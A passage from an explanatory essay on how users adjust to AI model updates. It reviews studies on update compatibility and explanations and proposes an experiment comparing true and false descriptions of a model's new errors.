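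Bansal and colleagues accept explaining the new model to users as an alternative, but doubt it will always be practical. As with update cards, busy experts may not keep up with frequent updates, and an update can change behaviour in too many places for anyone to write a readable summary. They see explanation and compatibility as complementary, because a more compatible update leaves users with less to learn. This seems right for systems with clear correct answers, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot's tone or caution, where users may disagree about which old responses were correct and worth protecting.

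### True explanations and false ones

None of these experiments tested whether a true explanation of an update helps people recover faster than a false one. Bansal and colleagues varied the update, not what they told people about it. Wang and Yin varied the explanations but kept the predictions the same, so people had no new errors to learn about. Mohanty and colleagues announced changes only in their second study, but its participants and tasks differed too much from those in the first for a fair comparison.

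Marvin's game would be a good place to start, because the researchers decide when Marvin is wrong, so they know which explanation is true. After an incompatible update, one group could receive no message, a second only an announcement, a third a true description of Marvin's new errors, and a fourth an equally believable false one. The researchers could then count how many objects each group needed before its earnings recovered.

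The true description would probably help players more, since it would tell them when not to trust Marvin. It is less clear whether knowing the cause of the update, such as skewed training data, would also help them. The researchers could test this by giving another group the same description along with the cause.

The game also lets people correct a false explanation unusually quickly, because they see whether they were right after every object. In Bansal and colleagues' medical example, the doctor waits up to 30 days to learn whether a patient has returned to hospital, and a lender can wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. A version of the game with delayed results would show how long people keep following a false explanation and how many mistakes they make before abandoning it.
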